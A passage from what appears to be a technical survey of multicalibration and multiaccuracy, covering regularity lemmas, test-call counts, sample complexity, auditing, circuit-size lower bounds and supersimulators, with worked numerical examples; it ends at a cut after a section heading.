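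A predictor that meets the averaged condition at a stricter tolerance also meets the approximate version on every large piece. To get error at most ε on every piece of probability at least γ, we run the procedure with tolerance εγ/2 and then merge once more with intervals of width ε. On such a merged piece, the gaps on the finer pieces contribute at most (εγ/2)/γ = ε/2, and the final merging adds at most ε/2. About 1/ε pieces remain.

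### How many tests are enough

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan state their theorem for the version with the threshold γ. They give O(1/ε) pieces, O(1/ε²) calls to tests, and other computation of order log(|X|/ε)/(ε⁴γ). The number of pieces is right, and they prove it by the same kind of final merging. The number of calls is harder to justify, because it does not depend on γ. They take it from the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, but they get the small number of pieces from a predictor built by other algorithms with tolerance εγ/2. The splitting and merging argument needs O(1/(ε²γ²)) calls for this version. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 that is about 5 million, compared with 133 for the averaged condition.

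Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues also report that multicalibration with tolerance τ takes O(1/τ⁶) calls to a learner, a procedure that searches F for a test the predictor fails. Multiaccuracy takes O(1/τ²). At τ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million calls against 100. Multicalibration takes more calls because the predictor has to pass the tests even for predictions that few inputs receive. The paper adds that an earlier bound of this kind, for the hardcore lemma, "appears not to be correct".

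This count is an upper limit on the number of tests in the finished predictor, and the actual number can be much smaller. Some predictor with O(1/ε²) tests meets the averaged condition, and O(1/τ⁶) searches are enough for a known algorithm to find a predictor that meets it. Neither result shows that O(1/ε²) calls are enough for a guarantee on every piece of probability γ. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan expected better algorithms, because the early ones were meant to show that multicalibration was feasible, with less attention to efficiency.

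### When the truth looks constant on a piece

On each piece that satisfies the condition, no test can distinguish g from the constant v_P. The regularity lemma does not guarantee this, because a multiaccurate predictor can vary from one input to the next. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan base their main theorems on a four-part lemma about such pieces.

Choose x at random from one piece, and let the outcome y be 1 with probability g(x). Let v be the average of g on the piece, and let b, the piece's balance, be the smaller of v and 1 − v. Suppose |E[f·(g − v)]| ≤ ε for every f in F.

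(1) The outcomes look like independent coin flips. Suppose we replace y with a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability v, whatever x is. This is the earlier game between real and simulated outcomes, with the constant v as the predictor. Let T be a test that receives x and the outcome. If F contains T(x,1) and T(x,0), as before, then the replacement changes the average output of T by at most 2ε.

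(2) No test beats always guessing the majority by more than 2ε. Read f(x) as the probability of guessing 1, and suppose first that v is at most 1/2, so that always guessing 0 is right with probability 1 − v. A guess based on f is right with probability E[f·g + (1 − f)·(1 − g)], which equals

1 − v + 2·E[f·(g − v)] − (1 − 2v)·E[f].

The middle term is at most 2ε, and the last term can only lower the total. The argument for v above 1/2 is the same with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged.

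(3) The inputs with outcome 1 look like the inputs with outcome 0. The difference y − v is 1 − v with probability v, and −v otherwise. Hence

E[f·(g − v)] = v(1 − v) · (E[f | y = 1] − E[f | y = 0]),

and the average of f differs between the two kinds of input by at most ε/(v(1 − v)). This is at most 2ε/b, because v(1 − v) is at least b/2.

(4) If g takes only the values 0 and 1, the piece holds a hardcore measure of density 2b. Multiply the probability of every input with g = 1 by 1/(2v), and of every input with g = 0 by 1/(2(1 − v)). Each kind of input now has total probability 1/2. No input's probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/(2b), so the new distribution has density 2b in the piece. A test f guesses g correctly under it with probability

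1/2 + ½·(E[f | g = 1] − E[f | g = 0]),

which by (3) is at most 1/2 + ε/b.

In a piece like group B, with v = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, always guessing 1 is right 90% of the time, and no test does better than 92%. The hardcore measure multiplies the weight of the 50 inputs with outcome 0 by 5 and the weight of the 450 with outcome 1 by 5/9. It has density 0.2, and no test is right on it more than about 55.6% of the time. When b is close to ε, the bounds in (3) and (4) become useless.

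Properties (1) and (3) are each as strong as the assumption, apart from small changes in F and ε, because the arguments for them also work in reverse. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan show that (2) is weaker. In their example, each n-bit string gets a random outcome, which is 1 with probability 3/4 if the first bit is 0, and always 1 if the first bit is 1. Always guessing 1 is right about 7/8 of the time, and with high probability only circuits of exponential size can do noticeably better. Yet the test that outputs the first bit has a gap of 1/2 − 7/16 = 1/16 between the outcomes and the constant 7/8, so it easily distinguishes the outcomes from coin flips that give 1 with probability 7/8 on every string. Property (4) is also weaker, since it follows from hardness alone by the hardcore lemma.

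At v = 1/2 the difference between (2) and the assumption disappears, because the last term in the formula for guessing is zero and a test's advantage over a coin flip is exactly twice its gap. Andrew Yao established this equivalence in 1982. The hardcore theorem uses (4), the dense model theorem uses (3), and the pseudoentropy theorem uses (1).

### Calibration over the whole domain only

Calibrated multiaccuracy applies the tests in F only to the whole domain, and applies only the constant test to each piece. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues describe how to achieve it by alternating between correcting a failed test, as in the regularity lemma, and recalibrating, which replaces each predicted value with the average of g over the inputs that receive it. Recalibration calls no tests and lowers the average squared error by at least the square of the average calibration error, so the number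 of test calls stays at O(1/ε²), as for multiaccuracy. Calibration to within τ adds only a lookup table with O(1/τ) entries.

Calibrated multiaccuracy rules out the coin predictor, but it is weaker than multicalibration, as the following predictor on the 1,000 inputs shows.

| Prediction | Inputs from A | of which outcome 1 | Inputs from B | of which outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 25 | 450 | 450 |
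| 0.45 | 450 | 225 | 50 | 0 |

Of the 500 inputs with prediction 0.95, 475 have outcome 1, and of the 500 with prediction 0.45, 225 do, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Its predictions average 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B, so it also passes every test that depends only on the group. But among the inputs of A with prediction 0.95, only half have outcome 1. Averaged over all 500 inputs with prediction 0.95, the test for A has a gap of 0.045, and an opposite gap over the 500 with prediction 0.45 cancels it. The predictor is therefore not multicalibrated at any tolerance below 0.045.

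Even so, Dwork, Lee and colleagues give a short proof that calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough for good decisions. Suppose that somebody chooses an action for each input and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcome. One policy is to take the action that would be best if the outcome were 1 with probability h(x). Because h is calibrated, this policy's average loss is nearly the same whether the outcomes come from g or from h. If they came from h, no other policy could do better. Each f in F can also be read as a policy, and by multiaccuracy its average loss is nearly the same under g and h. Under g, the average loss of the policy based on h is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂ more than that of the best policy in F, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the tolerances for calibration and multiaccuracy.

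A single predictor does this for every such loss function, a property called omniprediction. The coin predictor lacks this property. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right guess and 0.3 for abstaining. Someone using the coin predictor guesses on every input in A, for an average loss of 0.5 there, while someone using the predictor that outputs 0.5 on A abstains, for a loss of 0.3.

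However, the lemma about pieces where g looks constant does not carry over. In the table, the test for A separates g from the constant 0.95 on the first piece, so a result that must hold on each piece separately needs multicalibration.

### Three strengths of regularity for graphs

The averaged form of multicalibration averages each test's gaps over the pieces, so every piece may have a large gap on some test, as long as no single test has large gaps on many pieces. Dwork, Lee and colleagues call a predictor strictly multicalibrated if the worst gap on each piece, averaged over the pieces, is small. They separate the two notions using an m-by-m grid of inputs. In row i, the first i inputs have outcome 1, and the predictor gives every input the row's correct average, i/m. Each row has a test that picks out exactly its inputs with outcome 1. With 100 rows, no test has an average gap above 0.005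 in their measure of distance, but nearly every row has a large gap on its own test, and the worst gaps average about 1/3.

Rounding the predictions fixes this. If the predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance ε, and rounding leaves at most N different values and moves no prediction by more than η, then the rounded predictor is strictly multicalibrated with tolerance Nε + η. When outcomes are 0 or 1, a starting tolerance of ε² is enough to get a strict tolerance of 4ε. The version with the threshold γ covers every test on every large piece, so it is already strict on those pieces.

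For graphs, these notions correspond to regularity conditions of increasing strength. Given a partition of the n vertices into parts V₁ to V_k, the predictor assigns every pair of vertices between V_i and V_j the density of edges between those parts. For vertex sets S and T, let Δ_ij(S,T) be the number of edges between S ∩ V_i and T ∩ V_j, minus the number predicted. The conditions differ only in where the absolute value is taken and where S and T are chosen.

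- Multiaccuracy corresponds to the weak regularity of Frieze and Kannan: for all S and T, |Σ Δ_ij(S,T)| ≤ εn².
- Multicalibration corresponds to intermediate regularity: for all S and T, Σ |Δ_ij(S,T)| ≤ εn².
- Strict multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi regularity: Σ max |Δ_ij(S,T)| ≤ εn², with the maximum over S and T taken separately for each i and j.

Under weak regularity, surplus edges between one pair of parts can cancel missing edges between another. Intermediate regularity, which Dwork, Lee and colleagues introduced, prevents this cancellation but still uses the same S and T for the whole graph. Szemerédi's condition must hold even when the worst S and T are chosen separately for each pair of parts.

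*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) states Szemerédi's condition in its usual form. Two parts are γ-regular if the density between any two subsets, each containing at least a fraction γ of its part, differs from the density between the whole parts by at most γ. A partition into parts of nearly equal size is γ-regular if at most γk² pairs of parts are not γ-regular. This condition is equivalent to a bound on the sum above, up to a change of tolerance. In a γ-regular pair, |Δ_ij| is at most γ times the number of vertex pairs, since subsets below the size limit contain too few pairs to exceed that. The irregular pairs add at most about γn², so the sum is at most about 2γn². Conversely, each irregular pair has subsets where |Δ_ij| exceeds γ³ times the number of vertex pairs, so more than γk² of them would push the sum above about γ⁴n².

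The bound on the number of parts in Szemerédi's lemma is the tower of exponentials mentioned earlier, whereas strict multicalibration in general needs only about 1/ε pieces. The bounds differ because multicalibration allows all vertex pairs with nearly the same predicted density to be merged into one piece. That piece may combine many pairs of parts, and errors can cancel among them. Szemerédi's condition must hold for most pairs of parts separately, so it does not allow this merging.

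## Learning such a predictor from data

The constructions so far compute averages such as E[f·(g − h)] exactly, as if g were known on the whole domain. A lender has only records of past applicants, each with an outcome of 0 or 1, and must build the predictor from those. The regularity lemma guarantees that a simple passing predictor exists. How many records and how much computation a lender needs to find one are separate questions.

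The answers differ sharply in an example from cryptography. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, each with a small circuit and selected by a secret key. No efficient algorithm given values of a randomly selected member can tell it from a truly random function. Cryptographers believe that such families exist. Let g be a random member of one, and let F be all circuits up to a size s large enough to include g and 1 − g.

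A simple passing predictor exists, because g itself is one. About log |F|/ε² records are enough, and log |F| is only of order s·log s, so the obstacle is computation rather than sample size. Any h that passes the tests g and 1 − g agrees closely with g almost everywhere, so an efficient algorithm that found h from records could predict g on unseen inputs. No algorithm can do that for a truly random function, so this one would distinguish g from a random function.

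### Searching for a failed test

Most of the computation in the correction method goes into finding a test that the current predictor fails. The standard tool for this in learning theory is a weak agnostic learner. It receives samples (x, z) in which the label z is 1 or −1, and the correlation of a function f with the labels is the average of f(x)·z. If some function in F has correlation at least α, the learner returns a function with correlation at least β. The returned function may lie outside F, and β may be much smaller than α. The learner is called agnostic because its guarantee requires no assumptions about where the labels come from.

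To use it, we replace the label y of each record (x, y) with a random label z, which is 1 with probability (1 + y − h(x))/2 and −1 otherwise. This is a valid probability because y − h(x) lies between −1 and 1. For example, an applicant who repaid and had a prediction of 0.7 gets the label 1 with probability 0.65. For a given record, the average of z is y − h(x), so the correlation of f with the new labels is E[f·(g − h)], the multiaccuracy expression. Suppose F contains the negative of each of its tests. Then h passes at tolerance α if the learner finds nothing, and otherwise the function it returns gives the next correction.

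The earlier counts of 1/τ² calls for multiaccuracy and 1/τ⁶ for multicalibration are for the case β = τ. In general, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues give O(1/β²) calls for multiaccuracy, with or without calibration, and O(1/(τ²β⁴)) for multicalibration. Ignoring constants, a learner that detects correlations of 0.1 but returns functions with correlation only 0.01 needs about 10,000 calls for multiaccuracy and about 10 billion for multicalibration.

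How long one call to the learner takes depends on F. If F is a list of 500 groups, the learner can check them one by one. If F is the set of conjunctions of four attributes chosen from 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, it has about 41 billion members. If F is the class of small circuits, the pseudorandom example rules out any efficient learner. In general, a learner that responds only to correlations of at least the threshold α also cannot deliver a tolerance below α/2.

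### From a passing predictor back to a learner

A weak learner is enough to build a multiaccurate predictor. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues show that the converse is false. Even when some test correlates with the outcomes, it may not be possible to read off a function that does so from a multiaccurate predictor.

Suppose 800 applicants are split evenly between group C, where 300 repay, and group D, where 100 repay. A predictor assigns 1 to 300 members of C, of whom 200 repay, and to 100 members of D, none of whom repay. It assigns 0 to everyone else. Its average prediction matches the repayment rate in each group, 0.75 in C and 0.25 in D, so it passes every test that depends only on the group. But half of the 400 applicants with prediction 1 repay, and so do half of the 400 with prediction 0. No rule based on the prediction alone does better than a coin flip, while the rule "C repays,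 D does not" is right 75% of the time.

That rule has correlation 1/2 with the outcomes, and Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues prove that 1/2 is the exact threshold. If the best test has correlation α above 1/2, a multiaccurate predictor yields correlation of about 2α − 1. When the predictor takes only the values 0 and 1, this follows by counting. A test that is right 90% of the time disagrees with the truth on 10% of inputs, and multiaccuracy means it also disagrees with the predictor on 10%. The predictor can therefore be wrong on at most 20% of inputs.

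Their result concerns functions of the prediction alone. It does not make multiaccuracy easy to achieve, as the pseudorandom example shows.

The converse holds if the predictor is also calibrated. Suppose both tolerances are τ and the best test in F has correlation α. A multiaccurate predictor then differs from 1/2 by at least α/2 − τ on average. If it is also calibrated, guessing the likelier outcome has correlation at least twice that average distance minus 2τ, and so at least α − 4τ, which is nearly as good as the best test. Agnostic learning is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

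### How many samples

For a finite class F of tests, multiaccuracy takes about log |F|/ε² samples, so going from a thousand tests to a million only doubles the number of samples. Calibration alone takes about 1/ε² samples, because one can estimate the overall average outcome and predict it everywhere.

Multicalibration requires more samples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, for the averaged condition, in which the gaps on all pieces together must be at most ε. This rate applies when the number of groups may grow as a fixed power of 1/ε. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the rate is 1/ε². With three groups, for instance, there are at most eight patterns of membership, and estimating the average outcome for each pattern is enough.

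Rounding predictions to K values shows where the exponent 3 comes from. The rounding adds an error of about 1/K, and estimating K separate averages from n samples adds about √(K/n) in total. The two errors are equal at K = n^(1/3), where each is n^(−1/3). With 1,000 samples, K is 10 and each error is about 0.1.

The lower bound shows that no method can avoid this. The construction uses m equally likely inputs, numbered in order, with m slightly below 1/ε. The true probability rises in steps along these inputs, and a hidden string of bits shifts the steps by amounts of order 1/m. The proof has three parts.

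1. A multicalibrated predictor must be accurate here. On the piece with prediction v, the truth lies below v for small inputs and above v for large ones, so the sign of the error switches only once along the inputs. A small family of groups, whose number grows only as a power of log(1/ε), can be combined to approximate every such switch. Multiplying the errors by their signs turns them into absolute errors, so the average absolute error is at most about ε·log m.
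2. An accurate predictor reveals the hidden string. The proof uses only strings that differ from one another in many places, so any two staircases are at least of order 1/m apart on average. A predictor with a smaller error than that is close to only one of them.
3. Finding the string takes many samples. Detecting a shift of 1/m in one probability takes about m² observations at that input, and there are m inputs, which gives m³.

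Part 1 does not apply to multiaccuracy, because the sign of the error depends on the prediction v, which is not an input to the tests in F. Only multicalibration applies these tests with v held fixed.

Some properties of an outcome, such as its variance, cannot be calibrated on their own. Suppose the outcome is always 1 at one input and always 2 at another, equally likely input. A correct variance predictor gives both inputs the value 0, which puts them in a single piece, but the variance within that piece is 1/4. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, therefore predict several properties in order, such as the mean, then the variance around it, then the skewness (how lopsided the outcomes are). Each combination of predicted values is a piece. With k properties, this takes about 1/ε^(k+2) samples, since a grid with spacing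 ε has about 1/ε^k cells and each needs about 1/ε² samples.

The table evaluates the rates for test classes of size polynomial in 1/ε. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful. The next subsection explains the two rows for calibrated multiaccuracy.

| Guarantee | Rate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
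| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | 1/ε^(5/2) | 320 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 460 | 220,000 |
| Multicalibration of the mean | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Two properties, such as a quantile and the average loss beyond it | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Earlier upper bounds for multicalibration were much higher. When its error guarantee is converted to the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁷ samples, or 10 million at ε = 0.1. Methods from 2022 reduced this to 1/ε⁴, and an online algorithm from 2025, which processes samples one at a time, reached 1/ε³.

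### Random predictions and fixed ones

Many of the algorithms with the best rates output a randomized predictor, which draws each prediction afresh from a distribution that depends on x. Two identical applicants can then receive different scores, and an auditor cannot reproduce a decision. Drawing one prediction for each input and reusing it would avoid both problems, but it can destroy calibration.

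Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an example with two equally likely inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A randomized predictor gives the first input 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, and reverses these probabilities for the second input. The outcome is 1 in one third of the cases where it predicts 1/3 and in two thirds of the cases where it predicts 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if we fix a prediction of 1/3 or 2/3 for each input, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

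Fixing a randomized predictor's coin flips does no harm if every input is rare, because the errors from many small choices average out. Estimating an input's outcome directly works if the input is very common. Inputs of intermediate frequency are harder, and Noarov and Roth handle them with confidence intervals. The more often an input appears in the data, the narrower the interval for its average outcome, and the randomized predictor may only use values near that interval. This leaves little randomness to fix for common inputs. The resulting deterministic predictor needs about 1/ε³ samples, so randomness gives no advantage for multicalibration.

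For calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictors can need fewer samples than deterministic ones. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that randomized predictors need about log |F|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) samples, and deterministic ones about log |F|/ε² + (log |F|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3).

Their randomized method first learns an unrounded score, then moves it at random to one of the two nearest grid points. The average after rounding equals the score, so no test in F can detect the rounding. The rounding does introduce calibration errors, but those from neighbouring grid intervals have opposite signs at the point they share. If the grid is finer where scores are common, these errors are nearly equal in size and mostly cancel. With m intervals, the remaining error is about 1/m², compared with about 1/m for ordinary rounding. Balancing 1/m² against the learning error √(m/n) gives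 an error of n^(−2/5), so reaching error ε takes about ε^(−5/2) samples.

The advantage is only a factor of about two at ε = 0.01 in the table, and it disappears once log |F| reaches about 1/ε, where both rates equal the multicalibration rate. Computation may matter more in practice, because the randomized method is efficient while the deterministic construction can take exponential time.

### What it costs not to list the tests

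The methods behind the 1/ε³ rate go through F test by test, which is impossible when F is large or infinite. It is more realistic to assume access to an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle. Given a list of weighted inputs, the oracle returns the test in F with the largest weighted sum, and the learner does not control how it breaks ties. An ERM oracle is stronger than a weak learner because it finds the best test for the data.

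*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs about d/ε³ samples and d/ε⁶ oracle calls, where d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that the tests can label in every possible way. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ samples or more. A learner that can list the class, or a finite set of tests that approximates it, needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 100,000 samples and 100 million calls with the oracle, and about 11,000 samples with a list.

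When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that makes polynomially many oracle calls can avoid the extra samples. In the hard cases, the class contains a few planted tests that would reveal the hidden pattern in the data, along with a vast number of random decoys. Unless the learner already knows the pattern, for any weights it submits, some decoy scores at least as well as the planted tests. The oracle returns that decoy, so the learner has to recover the pattern from samples alone. Because these classes are built around hidden parameters, the bound limits what the oracle can reveal but does not prove that any class with an explicit description is hard to learn.

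### Checking somebody else's predictor

A regulator may want to measure the multicalibration error of a predictor that a company has already trained. For some classes, this is harder than building a good predictor.

If the predictor takes m different values, its error is the largest total, over tests f in F, of the absolute gaps of f on the m pieces. Computing it requires finding the best test and deciding whether each piece's gap counts as positive or negative. For a fixed choice of signs, at most two oracle calls find the best test, but there are 2^m choices. Okoroafor shows that even approximating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard for some classes whose ERM problem takes only linear time. The proof encodes MAX-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two sides with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex becomes a predicted value, and the choice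 of signs corresponds to the division into sides.

The strict form of the error, which Okoroafor calls the swap error, takes the worst test separately for each piece. Computing it therefore splits into m independent problems and needs only 2m oracle calls. For a predictor with 100 values, that is 200 calls, compared with about 10^30 for the ordinary error. But the swap error requires more samples, about md/ε² compared with (m + d)/ε².

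The strict error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a regulator who finds the strict error small can safely accept the predictor. But a large strict error does not imply a large ordinary one, as the earlier grid example showed. The ordinary error is also easy to estimate roughly, but the estimate can be off by a factor of √m, which is 10 for 100 values. A learner avoids the problem because it chooses the predictor and can control the error as it goes, without ever computing it exactly.

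### When an efficient algorithm has to find the predictor

Most theorems in this family concern circuits. A circuit handles only one input length, and there need not be an efficient way to find it. Cryptographers often want a uniform version, in which a single efficient algorithm produces the desired object for all input lengths. The game-theoretic proof doesn't provide one, because the min-max theorem is not constructive.

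Vadhan and Zheng (2013), in *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, replace the nonconstructive min-max theorem with an algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly finds a good reply to the opponent's current strategy, then shifts that strategy away from the moves the reply does well against. At the end it mixes all the replies. This gives uniform versions of several results, including the hardcore theorem.

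Their uniform regularity theorem replaces the class of tests with an efficient searcher, an algorithm that receives a predictor and looks for a test that distinguishes its outcomes from the true ones. For every such searcher, an efficient algorithm outputs a predictor against which the searcher's test has an advantage of less than ε. For one-bit outcomes, it succeeds with probability of order ε². The algorithm builds the predictor by repeatedly correcting it with the searcher's own tests, and stops after a random number of rounds. If the searcher almost always found a good test over O(1/ε²) rounds, the mixture of those tests would distinguish the true outcomes from every distribution of outcomes, including the true one, which is impossible.

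The predictor therefore depends on the searcher, and no single predictor has to pass every test in F. The theorem cannot promise more, because no efficient algorithm can learn a predictor that passes all small-circuit tests for the pseudorandom function g from the start of the section. The constant prediction 1/2 fails the test g badly, but it still satisfies the uniform theorem because no efficient searcher can find that test.

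### Ordinary loss minimization

Standard training methods often produce multiaccuracy as a by-product. Logistic regression predicts h(x) = σ(Σ w_f·f(x)), where the sum runs over the tests f in F and σ is the logistic function, which maps every number to one between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights w_f that minimise the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The derivative of this loss with respect to w_f is E[f·(h − y)]. At the minimum every derivative is zero, so E[f·(h − y)] = 0 on the training data for every f in F. If the common penalty λ·Σ|w_f| is added to the loss, each of these averages is at most λ in absolute value.

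On the 1,000 inputs, logistic regression on membership in group B gives the sensible predictor, 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. Logistic regression is not calibrated in general, but Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues point out that standard software for regression and calibration can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy. They know of no similarly easy way to achieve multicalibration, and they cite experiments in which multicalibration needed far more data than multiaccuracy.

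Minimising the squared error of a neural network can also give multicalibration, for most network sizes. Let the tests be networks with k units that see both the input x and the prediction h(x). Such a test can single out a range of predictions, so passing all of them is a form of multicalibration. Suppose h has the smallest average squared error of any network with n units, but fails a test f by more than ε. Then h + ε·f, a network with about n + k units, has an average squared error lower than h's by more than ε², so the best network of that size does too.

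If the size increases in steps of about k units, the best network can fail at no more than 1/(4ε²) of these sizes, because the error starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot go below 0, as in the correction method. The limit is 25 sizes at ε = 0.1 and 2,500 at ε = 0.01.

The argument does not identify the exceptional sizes. It also assumes that training finds a network whose error on the whole population is close to the minimum for its size, which gradient descent on a finite sample does not guarantee.

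## How large the predictor has to be

If F consists of all circuits of size at most s, the correction method makes on the order of 1/ε² calls to them, so it gives a predictor of size O(s/ε²) for any target. With s = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the method makes at most 25 calls and the predictor has size roughly 250,000. The predictor passes every test of size up to 10,000, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that it passes tests of its own size.

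Trevisan and colleagues remark that a predictor smaller than its tests would be far more useful, but they give two arguments that the ideal theorem of this kind cannot hold. In that theorem, the predictor's size would be at most a fixed polynomial C(n), and the predictor would pass all tests of size C(n)^(log n), which eventually exceeds every polynomial. Every high-entropy distribution would then have a sampler of fixed polynomial size whose output no efficient observer could tell from the distribution itself.

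### Targets built to defeat a given size

One argument uses an extractor, a function Ext from n-bit strings to a single bit whose output is close to a fair coin flip for every input distribution in some class. Trevisan and Vadhan had shown that an extractor exists for the class of high-entropy distributions that circuits of size C can sample, as long as C grows more slowly than any exponential in n. The extractor has size polynomial in C.

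Let the target g be Ext. The uniform distribution is easy to sample, so Ext outputs 1 on about half of all strings. A predictor h whose average is far from 1/2 fails the constant test, so suppose h averages about 1/2. We can sample from h by rejection, as before. Ten attempts leave a failure probability of about one in a thousand, so the sampler is about ten times as large as h. The sampler gives no string more than about twice its uniform probability, so its output has high min-entropy.

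If the sampler has size at most C, the extractor outputs 1 on about half of the samples, so E[Ext·h] is about half of E[h], or 1/4. But E[Ext·g] is about 1/2, because g and Ext are the same function. So every predictor of size below roughly C/10 fails the test Ext by about 1/4, and the size of Ext is only polynomial in C.

The other argument is more direct and uses the scale from −1 to 1. It needs a target g that has correlation at most 0.1 with every circuit of size S but can be computed by a circuit not much larger than S. A completely random function meets the first requirement but usually takes about 2^n/n gates to compute. Trevisan and colleagues therefore draw g from a family of hash functions with limited independence. The values of g on any K inputs are independent fair coin flips, where K is a suitable multiple of S·log S, but its values on more than K inputs may be dependent.

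For any fixed circuit f, the correlation E[f·g] is an average of coin flips. A version of the Chernoff bound that needs only this much independence shows that the correlation exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 2^(−c·S·log S), where c grows with K. There are 2^(O(S·log S)) circuits of size S, because describing each of the S connections takes about log S bits. When K is large enough, these probabilities add up to less than 1 over all the circuits, so some g in the family has correlation at most 0.1 with every one of them.

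In one standard construction of g, x is an element of a finite field, the K random choices are the coefficients of a polynomial, and g(x) is one bit of the polynomial's value at x. Evaluating the polynomial takes about K multiplications of n-bit numbers, so g has size about nS, apart from logarithmic factors. No h of size S can pass all tests up to the size of g, because g is itself one of these tests. Its correlation with the target, which is also g, is 1, but its correlation with h is at most 0.1, so h fails the test by at least 0.9. If h takes intermediate values, cutting it off at a random threshold, as in the correction proof, reduces it to the two-valued case.

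The hash functions show that a predictor must have size at least about s/n to pass all tests of size s, while the correction method needs size O(s/ε²). The lower bound rules out a general theorem in which predictors of size s pass all tests of size s², or any higher power of s, once s is a little larger than n. It does not exclude a predictor that is smaller than its tests by a factor below n.

### Counting calls to the tests

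Another kind of lower bound is on the number of calls to the tests. In *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, Chen, Chung and Liao (2018) studied a problem from cryptography in which an observer sees x together with ℓ bits of related information, perhaps leaked from a device. A simulator must compute substitute bits from x that no test in a given class can tell from the real ones. When ℓ = 1, this is the game with real and simulated outcomes. They constructed a simulator that is more complex than the tests by a factor of about 2^ℓ/ε². They also proved that this factor is necessary, up to logarithmic factors, for simulators that use the tests only as black boxes and satisfy one further mild restriction. A black-box simulator can run a test on an input and use the answer, but it cannot use the test's internal workings.

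A small example shows where a number like 1/ε² comes from. Let the input be 63 independent random bits, each 1 or −1, and let the i-th test output the i-th bit. The target g is the majority of the bits, so each bit agrees with g about 55% of the time and has a correlation of about 0.101 with it. If a predictor sees the input only through the tests and calls at most 62 of them, at least one bit has no influence on its prediction and therefore has zero correlation with it. The predictor then fails that bit's test at tolerance 0.1. Any such predictor must therefore call all 63 tests to pass, and similar examples for other tolerances ε require about 0.64/ε² calls.

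The majority of 63 bits is still very easy to compute. The number of calls gives a bound on circuit size only if the predictor can't get the same information with a smaller circuit than it needs to run each test in full. The black-box restriction guarantees this. Under it, a predictor of size s′ can pass only tests of size up to about ε²·s′, so at ε = 0.01 the tests must be about 10,000 times smaller than the predictor. Without the restriction, this limit can fail. For instance, if g has a small circuit, then h = g passes tests of every size without calling any of them.

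### Letting the size depend on the target

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, showed that a small change to the statement makes these obstacles disappear. A supersimulator is a predictor that passes tests much larger than itself. For every target g on n-bit strings with values 0 and 1, every power k and every tolerance ε, there is a size s between n and

n^(k^(O(1/ε²)))

and a predictor of size at most s that passes all tests of size up to s^k. With k = 100, a predictor of size s passes tests of size s¹⁰⁰.

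The theorem was already implicit in the work by Dwork, Kim and colleagues on outcome indistinguishability, in a version where the tests may have access to the predictor's code. A related result had appeared earlier, in research on how two parties can agree on a secret key. The 2026 paper by Dwork and Tankala on property testing contains all the results of the first preprint and supersedes it.

The simplest proof changes one step of the correction method.

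1. Start with h = 1/2 everywhere. Its size s is at most n.
2. Look for a test of size at most s¹⁰⁰ that h fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, correct h with this test. The new circuit contains the old one and the test, so its size is about s¹⁰⁰. Let s be the new size and go back to step 2.

In the ordinary correction method, step 2 searches the same class every time, whereas here the class grows with the predictor. The proof that the process stops still works because it only compares the squared error before and after one correction, so the failed tests in different rounds need not belong to the same class. Each failure lowers the average squared error by at least ¾ε², where the factor ¾ allows for rounding the predictions to keep their binary expansions short. Since the initial squared error is at most 1/4, there are at most 1/(3ε²) failures, or 33 at ε = 0.1.

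The table follows the worst case for ε = 0.1 and k = 100. It omits constant factors in the sizes.

| Failures so far | Size of the predictor | Tests to pass | Squared error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n | up to n^100 | 0.25 |
| 1 | n^100 | up to n^10,000 | 0.2425 |
| 2 | n^10,000 | up to n^(10⁶) | 0.235 |
| 33 | n^(10⁶⁶) | up to n^(10⁶⁸) | 0.0025 |

A 34th failure would make the squared error negative. If no earlier predictor passes, the one in the last row must.

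The squared error also limits how many sizes can be bad for a given target g. If the predictor with the smallest squared error at one size in the second column fails one of its tests, the best predictor of the next size has a squared error smaller by at least ¾ε². So at most 33 sizes can be bad for the same g, however far we continue the column. The same reasoning limited the exceptional sizes of neural networks, a similarity that Dwork and Tankala point out.

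### How this avoids the lower bounds

The difference lies in the order of two choices.

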